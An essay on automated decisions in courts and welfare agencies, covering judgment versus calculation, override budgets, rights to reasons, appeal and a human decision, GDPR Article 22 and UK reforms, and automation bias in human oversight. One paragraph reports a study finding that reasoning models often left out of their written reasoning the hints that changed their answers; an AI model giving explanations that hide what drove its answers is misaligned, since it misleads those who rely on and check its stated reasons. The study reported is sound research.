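Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the classic case for the objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people confided in it. Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. A program can decide, because deciding means working out which option meets given criteria. Choosing requires judgment, which depends on values and on the experience of living as a human being among others. He concluded that people shouldn't give computers tasks that call for wisdom.

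Weizenbaum's colleagues, such as John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum answered that a computer might reach correct verdicts, but would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept.

Weizenbaum's argument makes a claim about ability and a claim about morality, and language models have weakened the claim about ability. If someone tells a current model that a man goes to the cinema every Tuesday but broke his leg this morning, it will usually predict that he'll stay at home, even though no programmer wrote a rule for broken legs. Given the widow's letter, it could also flag that arrears aren't regular income.

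On Weizenbaum's view, the widow should have her case considered by someone who knows what it is to be cold, whatever a computer is able to do. McCarthy's side could answer that she mainly wants the heating grant, and that a sympathetic refusal would leave her just as cold. This answer is strongest when the computer finds more of the people whom the rule fails, which an agency can measure.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning" from "judgment". Reckoning, which computers do well, includes calculating and finding patterns. Judgment also requires a commitment to getting things right about the world itself, and responsibility for acting on the answer. An official with judgment knows that a tidy file can be false, and she cares whether it is. Smith thought existing methods were not leading to machines with judgment, though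 he didn't say such machines were impossible.

Smith's distinction is hard to test from outside. If a model notices that a doctor's note is a year out of date and asks for a new one, it does what a conscientious official would do. Smith could say that the model is still only reckoning, because nothing is at stake for it. Even if he is right, an agency has to look at what a model does across many cases to know whether it would serve the widow well.

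### A language model and federal judges

*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had decided the same war crimes appeal in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was and very little by precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had, and Posner and Saran couldn't make it behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

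*Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute over a road accident that 61 federal judges had decided. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time.

The judges' departures from the law don't qualify as the wise exceptions that Aristotle recommended. In the war crimes case, the details that made the defendant sympathetic had no bearing on the legal question, and the judges didn't mention them in their written reasons. The experiments also don't show that a model would correctly handle a case where following the rule gives a bad result, because neither case was designed to be one. A more useful test would hide a few real exceptions among hundreds of ordinary files, then count how many the model and the judges each found and how many ordinary files they wrongly treated as exceptions.

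### What else discretion lets in

Officials find exceptions by looking at things outside the file, some of which should not count. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that a judge can see remorse or a gang tattoo that no database records, but that the defendant's manner and the judge's own tiredness can also sway the decision. They add that judges often override risk scores and that there is little evidence on when this helps.

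Prejudice can enter the same way. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Sanford Schram and colleagues gave Florida welfare case managers invented cases in which a client had broken a rule, and asked whether they would cut off the client's benefits. A previous penalty on the client's record made case managers more likely to punish a client with a Black-sounding name, but not one with a white-sounding name. Amsterdam's caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch applicants, also had discretion. An official may also make more exceptions for people who argue well, or whose children argue for them.

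Exceptions can also disadvantage other people. Australia's health department says that aged-care money is limited and that standard criteria distribute it fairly. Head Topics reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. If an assessor approves a client for a higher level of help out of sympathy, someone else may wait longer.

These are good reasons to limit and record overrides, but weaker reasons to abolish them. When a program decides every case and officials can change a few of its decisions, their prejudices can affect only those few, and an auditor can read the reasons for each change.

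### Rationing exceptions

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how an official should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, a standard rule gives each scarce place to the needier of two households, but a caseworker can override it if the other household would benefit more. Each time, she compares the gain from using an override now with the gain she could expect from saving it.

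Suppose an official has one override left and two more cases to decide. In half of all cases the rule is already right, and in the other half an override gains 10 points of welfare. Saving the override for the last case gains 5 points on average, so she should override the first case whenever that would help, which is half the time. Now suppose 90% of useful overrides gain 2 points and 10% gain 82. The average is the same, so she should still use her override on the first case only if it gains more than 5 points, but now that happens only 5% of the time. How often she should override the first case depends on whether the gains are similar in size or a few are enormous, as with broken legs, and not on the units used to measure welfare.

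The researchers also studied records from homelessness services in St Louis. They inferred a standard rule from past decisions and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year, and steered people towards types of housing where places had just come free. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing, but if they don't, a family's chance of an exception may depend partly on the day it asks.

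The model assumes that the caseworker knows what each override would gain, which Meehl doubted. A strict quota also means that once she has used her last override, the next person with a broken leg gets the standard result. An agency could instead set an override rate that triggers scrutiny without blocking further overrides. At 200,000 aged-care assessments a year, for example, a 3% rate would mean 6,000 overrides, few enough for a review team to read the reasons for every one.

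## Whether people are owed reasons, an appeal and a human decision

A review team that reads every override sees only the results that assessors chose to change. Someone whose result stood may still want to know the reasons for the program's decision, to contest it, or to have a person decide her case. These are three separate claims, though people often group them together as a "right to an explanation" or a "right to a human decision". An institution can meet any one of them without meeting the other two.

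### Reasons, appeals and human deciders

In the United States, a lender has to tell a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. The lender doesn't have to offer an appeal or a conversation with anyone.

A system can also offer an appeal without giving reasons or involving a person. A city could let drivers contest a parking fine by uploading a photo of their permit, and have a second program cancel or confirm the fine without comment. Something similar already works in commerce. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese describes eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who needed it were apparently more inclined to come back than customers who never had a dispute.

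A person can decide without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. The US Supreme Court declines to hear most of the cases people bring to it. The justices make those decisions themselves, usually without explanation, and no higher court can reverse them.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows that a person can get a human decision and an appeal without getting full reasons. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Loomis objected that the score rested on statistics about other people and that he couldn't find out how it weighed his answers, because the formula was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge, and he never learned what had produced the score. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), by the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi, quotes the court's view that the tool merely gave the judge "more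 complete information".

The claims support one another. Suppose an agency refuses a woman a grant of 800, and an appeal would cost her a day's pay, or 100. If the letter gives no reasons and she thinks there is a 5% chance the agency is wrong, an appeal is worth 40 to her on average, so she won't appeal. If the letter states the income figure the agency used, and it is twice what she earns, her chance of winning might be 90%, and the appeal is worth 720. If the figure is correct, she knows not to spend a day on an appeal. Reasons therefore encourage appeals that ought to succeed and discourage the rest, which also saves the agency work.

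### Three sources of opacity

A decision is opaque if the people it affects can't find out how it was made. In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three causes, which need different remedies: secrecy, lack of skill and complexity.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to explaining a decision. Someone knows how the program works and won't tell, as with COMPAS and parts of Australia's aged-care algorithm. Organisations often argue that people would game the system if they knew how it worked, and sometimes this is right. If a fraud model flags claims that arrive after midnight, publishing that fact will make the flag useless within weeks. The argument is much weaker when people can improve their score only by doing what the organisation wants. For example, a lender that reveals that missed payments count against borrowers gives them a reason to pay on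 time.

Publishing the formula doesn't help people who can't read it. Few benefit claimants know what a regression equation is, and many would struggle with the conditions in an ordinary program. They need a plain explanation, or an adviser who can read the technical one for them. This opacity has little to do with how advanced the program is. Robodebt's central step was simple division, but hundreds of thousands of people didn't know it had happened.

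A model can be too complex to understand even if its owner publishes everything and the reader is an expert. An engineer can read any one of the decision trees in the New York bail model, but no short statement of what the trees do together would be accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) that organisations should avoid such models when the stakes are high. Following her advice sacrifices little accuracy where a simple model does nearly as well, as in the Fragile Families Challenge. It sacrifices more in reading mammograms, where nobody has a short formula that works.

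A language model can write a fluent explanation of its own answer, but the explanation may not match what produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested this by putting hints into questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but an agency would need to check a model's account before sending it out as the reasons for a decision.

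### A counterfactual explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way round complexity in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Instead of describing how the program works, the organisation tells the person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. A very simple lender shows how this goes. It calculates

score = income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

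and accepts anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant with an income of 45 and two missed payments scores 45 − 20 = 25, so the lender refuses her. With an income of 50 she would have scored 30 and passed. With one missed payment instead of two she would have scored 35 and passed.

The lender can therefore tell her in its letter that she would have got the loan if she had earned 5,000 more or missed one payment fewer. That explanation is short and true, and it requires no mathematics. The lender could produce the same kind of letter for a model with a million parts by rerunning it on altered facts until the result changed. The letter also helps her contest the facts. If one of the two missed payments was the bank's error, she now knows that correcting it would get her the loan.

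It gives her much less help in contesting the rule. The letter doesn't explain why one missed payment counts as much as 10,000 of income, or why the pass mark is 30 rather than 25, which would have let her through. The answers depend on how often similar borrowers defaulted and how much the lender loses when they do. The letter includes neither, so she can't tell from it whether the lender made up its numbers.

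There are usually several true counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to send. Suppose it also takes off 5 points for living in the east of the city. An applicant from the east with an income of 50 and two missed payments scores 50 − 20 − 5 = 25. She would have passed with an income of 55, or with her present income and an address outside the east. She might want to show the second counterfactual to a lawyer, so a lender that wished to avoid trouble would mention only the first.

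A counterfactual can also point to something the person can't do. She can't go back and make a payment she missed last year. She might be able to earn more, but if the formula gave points for years in the current job, moving to a better-paid one could lose her more points than it gained. And if the lender raised its pass mark to 35 in the meantime, she would reach 50 and be refused again. Researchers who work on "recourse", a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision, have tried to deal with these problems. According to Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, some limit the advice to facts within a person's control and others model what else would change as the person follows it. Another group argues that people need to be able to reverse such decisions dependably as circumstances change, not just escape a single refusal.

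Ji objects that all this work takes a goal such as credit or admission as given and doesn't ask how it came to seem worth pursuing. A refused borrower, for example, learns how to qualify for the loan but not whether borrowing is a good idea. That seems a lot to expect from a refusal letter, but the objection is stronger when a system also advises people on which course or career to choose.

### Why a person should decide

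Even a complete explanation wouldn't satisfy people who think a person should have made the decision. Many of them appeal to dignity. They argue that a decision about someone's liberty or children is also a judgment of her, and that it respects her only if whoever makes it can recognise her as a person. They believe no program can do this, so even a correct result treats her as one more item in a batch.

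Few people feel insulted, though, when a speed camera generates their fine. The fine depends on the car's speed, and hardly anyone thinks less of the driver for it. A ruling that a mother is unfit to raise her son is different because it condemns her. The argument from dignity therefore seems to apply to a fairly small class of decisions, mainly those that assign blame or judge someone's character. Most tax and benefit decisions fall outside that class, unless they include an accusation of fraud, as Michigan's did.

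Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that another jury could one day try her. Knowing this may make her more careful, but it also has political value because no citizen stands permanently above the others. A computer can never stand trial, so it can't be part of this arrangement among equals, even if it decided more accurately than people do.

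In practice, judges and officials often can't change places with the people in front of them. A judge of sixty will never be tried in a juvenile court, and a caseworker with a secure pension is unlikely to claim the benefit she administers. Defenders can answer that she could still lose everything, and that the same rules would then apply to her. But those rules also apply to the people who write ordinary benefits software, so if being subject to the rules is enough, their software passes the test too.

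Brennan-Marquez and Henderson therefore need the stronger claim that whoever applies the rule to a particular case must also be subject to it. The claim is most convincing when applying the rule takes judgment. When a jury decides whether a frightened man used reasonable force, it matters that the jurors could imagine being the man or the person he hit. It matters much less when the question is whether someone's income was under 12,000.

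Solove and Matsumi argue against what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that people decide so badly that computers must do better. They agree that people often decide badly, but they think a computer makes a different decision, one that gives more weight to whatever is easy to count, rather than the same decision without the faults. They cite the anthropologist James Scott, who showed how states simplify things to measure them, and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who warned that measurable facts could "dwarf" those that are harder to measure. To illustrate what numbers leave out, they point out that a plot summary of a Shakespeare play omits the language, which is the most important part.

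Suppose two elderly men each need help with washing three times a week. One lives with a daughter, and the other has just lost his wife and has stopped cooking. They would get the same rating from a form that records only the washing, but an assessor who visited both men at home would rate them differently.

One of Solove and Matsumi's main examples, however, is a magazine's ranking of American law schools, which needs no artificial intelligence. The magazine's staff chose a crude formula, and students and employers rely on it. The assessor also applies a formula if her manager makes her fill in the form and add up the points. A right to a human decision wouldn't help the widower unless the person deciding was also free to consider what the form leaves out. The complaint about quantification also applies less to language models than to a points table, because they can take in a daughter's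 letter without anyone first turning it into a score. But Solove and Matsumi also argue that computers lack the emotion and moral judgment that decisions about people call for, and a model's ability to read letters doesn't answer that objection.

### The right to a better decision

In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible grounds for such a right and concluded that none supported it. Coglianese defends and extends his conclusions in The Regulatory Review.

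Huq doubts that computers are more opaque than officials. Police officers stop people in the street, and legislatures change people's lives, without giving adequate justification. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. The war crimes experiment supports him. The federal judges' written reasons left out the details that had swayed them, which suggests that a judge's reasons may be no more complete than a language model's.

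Huq thinks concern for dignity may well favour automated decisions. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a stranger with power over someone may go through her failings in public, rank her within minutes, and perhaps decide against her out of dislike. A computer at least doesn't look down on her. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decider is partly habit, and that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to people's children. Most applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment picked the AI interviewer when they had the choice, which is some evidence that preferences already vary. But people may feel differently about a computer that turns them down than about one that only asks questions.

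Coglianese concludes that people are owed the better decision, whether an official or a computer makes it. If a program makes fewer mistakes than officials do, a right to have an official decide would entitle people to a worse service, possibly after a wait of years. He thinks some people may eventually demand a right to have a computer decide. Neither he nor Huq wants to automate everything at once. Huq accepts that computers may do worse when a decision involves a fundamental choice of values, and Coglianese wants governments to test and audit systems thoroughly.

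The difficulty is that "better" is ambiguous. Huq includes due process, privacy and equality in it as well as accuracy. Someone who believes that due process requires a human hearing can therefore accept his whole argument and still insist on the hearing. If "better" means only "more accurate", the claim is clearer but leaves out part of what people object to. Suppose a program is right in 95% of cases and officials in 90%. If the program wrongly refuses a man money for heating, he has had the more accurate procedure but still needs to know the reasons and have a way to challenge them. A government could give him both and still let the program make the decision.

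A right to the better decision is also hard for one person to enforce. She can find out whether an official read her file, but only the agency could collect the figures that show whether the program makes fewer mistakes than officials do. This suggests keeping the human decision as the default until the agency has published evidence that a program does better on the cases in question. Coglianese could accept this, since he asks for the same tests, although people would stay in long queues while the agency gathered the evidence.

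Of the three claims, the claim to a human decision is the hardest to defend as a general right. It is strongest where a decision assigns blame or depends on values. The claims to reasons and an appeal withstand nearly all of Huq's doubts, because even a better program makes mistakes, and somebody has to be able to find them.

### Article 22 and two court rulings

France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing any ruling about a person's behaviour on a computer-generated profile. The European Union adopted a broader rule in 1995 and strengthened it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

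Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Another article entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR therefore recognises claims to reasons, an appeal and a human decision, but the right to a human decision has the most exceptions.

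Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to escape it by having a clerk sign off on decisions that follow the credit score. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had given a lender a score for an applicant, whom the lender then refused. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave a general outline but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

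The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know the formula. The Court's test depends on what determines the result in practice, which is right for the clerk who never disagrees. But the Court gave no figure for how strongly a lender has to draw on a score, and if the clerk really weighs other evidence, Article 22 may not apply. The EU's AI Act, which also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, fills part of this gap by letting people ask what role such a system played in a significant decision, even if a person made it.

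In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation, since that word appears only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and the Court decided that it does. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

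This comes very close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, and it shares their weaknesses. The refused borrower could learn that an income of 50 would have been enough and still not know why each missed payment lowered the score by 10 points. The Court was firmer on secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see, a procedure that was absent in Loomis.

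### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The main change is to the contract exception. A lender that relies on it has to show that automating the decision is necessary, and regulators have doubted that it is when a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter that a person could have made the decision. A small lender with forty applications a week could automate the decisions on all of them without asking for consent, even if one clerk could easily read them.

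The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, at first seemed to have stopped the Commission's amendment to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a compromise text that deleted the amendment and left the article unchanged. EDRi had feared that the amendment would make automated decisions easier to justify whenever a contract was involved.

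The change seems to have come back by the summer. The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has a recital on Article 22. It restores the wording the Commission had replaced, that people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it also appears to keep the Commission's point that, for contracts, an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have taken it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

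The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026. An outline by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, lists changes on pseudonymised data, cookies and data breaches, but doesn't mention Article 22. That omission doesn't establish that the Council's mandate leaves the change out, and the June draft suggests that the part about contracts may have survived. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The two bodies can negotiate only after that, and the present Article 22 applies until they agree on a text.

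### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. By default, they allow most of the automated decisions that Article 22 prohibited unless an exception applied.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions by computer alone | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed if the organisation provides safeguards |
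| Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Forbidden, with narrower exceptions | Still forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
| Test for "solely" automated | Not defined in the article; the Court looks at what determines the result | No "meaningful human involvement" |

Under the British rules, a lender can refuse applicants by computer without showing that automation is necessary or that the applicants consented. It has to give them information about the decision, let them make representations, and allow them to contest the result and get a person to intervene. Britain has kept the claims to reasons and an appeal, but lets people ask for a human decision only after the automated one. This is close to what Huq's argument would support, though he might ask why the review has to be human.

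The British test for "solely" is clearer than the European one. When organisations judge whether a person's involvement in a decision is meaningful, they have to consider how much the decision relies on profiling, which means using someone's data to predict things like their reliability or health. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could change the definition without a new Act of Parliament.

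### Decisions nobody knows are automated

All these rights depend on people knowing that a computer made the decision. A claimant who thinks an official read her file won't ask for a human review. An Australian review examined what 23 government agencies disclose about their automated decisions. Such reviews have to look beyond what agencies publish, because an agency that discloses no automated decisions may still make them.

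Sometimes the organisation doesn't know either, as Britain's data protection regulator found at many of the employers it examined. For example, suppose 400 people apply for a job, software scores them all, and a recruiter carefully reads the 50 files with the highest scores and invites eight people to an interview. She can truthfully say she chose the eight, but no person had any part in rejecting the 350 with lower scores.

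Each of those 350 is probably entitled to the British safeguards, since losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. An employer who believes the recruiter made the decision will send them a standard rejection that doesn't mention the safeguards. Compliance needn't take much work. If one in ten asked for a person to look again, the recruiter would have 35 more files to read, fewer than she read the first time.

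## Whether human oversight catches a computer's errors

Rereading rejected applications helps the applicants only if the reviewer can tell which rejections were wrong. Most rules on automated decisions similarly rely on a person to stop a program's bad decisions before they take effect. Suppose a program refuses a man housing help because it counted a loan as income. To correct the error, the reviewer has to notice the loan among his bank deposits, know that loans don't count, have the authority to reverse the refusal, and have enough time to read his statement. Researchers have studied all four conditions and found that each fails fairly often.

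### Watching for rare mistakes

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns industrial control rooms. It argued that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Engineers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the jobs they don't know how to automate, including watching for faults. Yet experiments had already shown that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, she is badly placed to check its decisions and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge added that an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand loses the skill she needs when the computer fails.

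A program's errors may become harder for reviewers to catch as the program improves, because the errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

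A better program still leaves fewer errors, even when the reviewer misses a larger share of them. If the program is wrong 1% of the time and she misses 30% of its errors, 3 errors get through in every 1,000 cases. If it is wrong half the time and she misses 7%, 35 get through. But she catches only 7 errors per 1,000 cases with the first program, compared with 465 with the second.

### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

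Reviewers also miss errors because the computer has already given an answer. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use that term for mistakes people make when they rely on a computer's cues instead of looking at the evidence. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the computer didn't report it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the computer.

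In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, described an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

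Professional pilots did no better in a related experiment, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence to act on.

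Skitka's students thought the aid was right only about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed it even though they underrated it, so too much trust may not explain their mistakes, and warning people that a computer makes mistakes may not help much. An aid can also improve the average decision while making people worse at catching its errors. The students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right.

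Experience gives people some protection against following a computer's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers first gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, so the figures don't measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

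*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial from the summer of 2025 involving 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. But the others were offered good advice on all six cases, and the trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help on three cases rather than from being misled.

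Bad advice does less damage when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with eight pathologists in which the AI model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. AI support turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 9.1% of the observations and reduced accuracy in 0.6%.

### When a correction adds an error

Meehl's doubts about overriding formulas apply to reviewers too, since every correct decision they overturn adds an error. Suppose a system errs in 500 of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 200 of those errors. If she also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 285 errors, and the total rises to 585. If she overturns 1%, she adds 95, and the total falls to 395. Her review reduces the total only if she overturns less than about 2.1% of the correct decisions.

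For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer who wrongly overturned 3% of correct decisions made 485 overrides in total, and about 41% of them were right. As the system improves, she can make fewer wrongful overrides before they outnumber the errors she corrects. If the system erred in only 100 cases and she still caught 40% of the errors, she would have to wrongly overturn less than 0.4% of the correct decisions to reduce the number of errors.

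Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they may not be. If wrongly refusing someone money for heating is much worse than wrongly paying it, a reviewer who readily overturns refusals could increase the number of errors and still do more good than harm.

### The bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Researchers struggle to measure how often real overrides are right, because the outcome of the rejected option usually stays unknown. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to measure this for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city. For each defendant, the judge saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The judge also saw facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges. Between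 October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will probably see more of them miss court, but that may only reflect her leniency. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so that any difference would come from whom she released, not how many. If she released 80 defendants in 100, the researchers asked what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

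Some of those 80 would be people she had jailed, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. As in the New York bail study, the researchers used the roughly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Among defendants below a given risk score, they measured how the misconduct rate changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extended that trend to estimate the rate if all of them had been released.

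At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a rate of missed court dates and new arrests 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance in choosing when to override it.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years on the bench, and they overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they considered mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race. They also overreacted after hearing that a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime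 while on release, and released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. The drop was about 12 percentage points at its largest, and did not appear among the stronger judges.

These results depend on extending the trend correctly. Without using the random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers extended the trend in several different ways, and when they looked only at violent crime, which a judge might reasonably care about most.

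To keep the good overrides and stop the bad ones, a court would have to track each judge's results over hundreds of cases, because it couldn't tell them apart by counting overrides or reading CVs. Removing every judge's power to override would improve the average decision, but the court would lose the benefit of the judges whose overrides were improving decisions.

### Person and computer together

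*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with a computer did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This contradicts what supporters of oversight often assume, that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone. Adding the computer helped when people were better at the task, but adding people made things worse when the computer was better, probably because someone who is worse at a task is also worse at telling when to ignore advice about it.

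Medical trials with language models mostly fit this pattern. In one from 2024, 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, the doctors with AI didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

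Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw a program's answer with its sources and could revise her own. With the program's help, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's figures imply that the program alone was right on about 87.5% of the questions that three doctors rated, so a doctor who copied its answers would probably have done better still.

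These findings all concern average accuracy in exams and invented cases over a few hours. Reviewers in an office check the same system for years, and may come to trust it more or grow tired of its alerts. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

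### The risk of disagreeing

A reviewer who spots an error may still not correct it. Australia's aged-care assessors, for example, can't override the funding level. Officials who can override a decision may worry about the consequences of being wrong.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction behind it. Judges already had access to risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with a low or moderate predicted risk. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%. The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had previously ignored. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline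 cases.

The calculation behind the predictions hadn't changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, part of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The data are consistent with this explanation, but they aren't evidence of what the judges were thinking. In Kentucky, sharing the blame made it easier to be lenient, and a recommendation to refuse or detain could also make it easier to be harsh.

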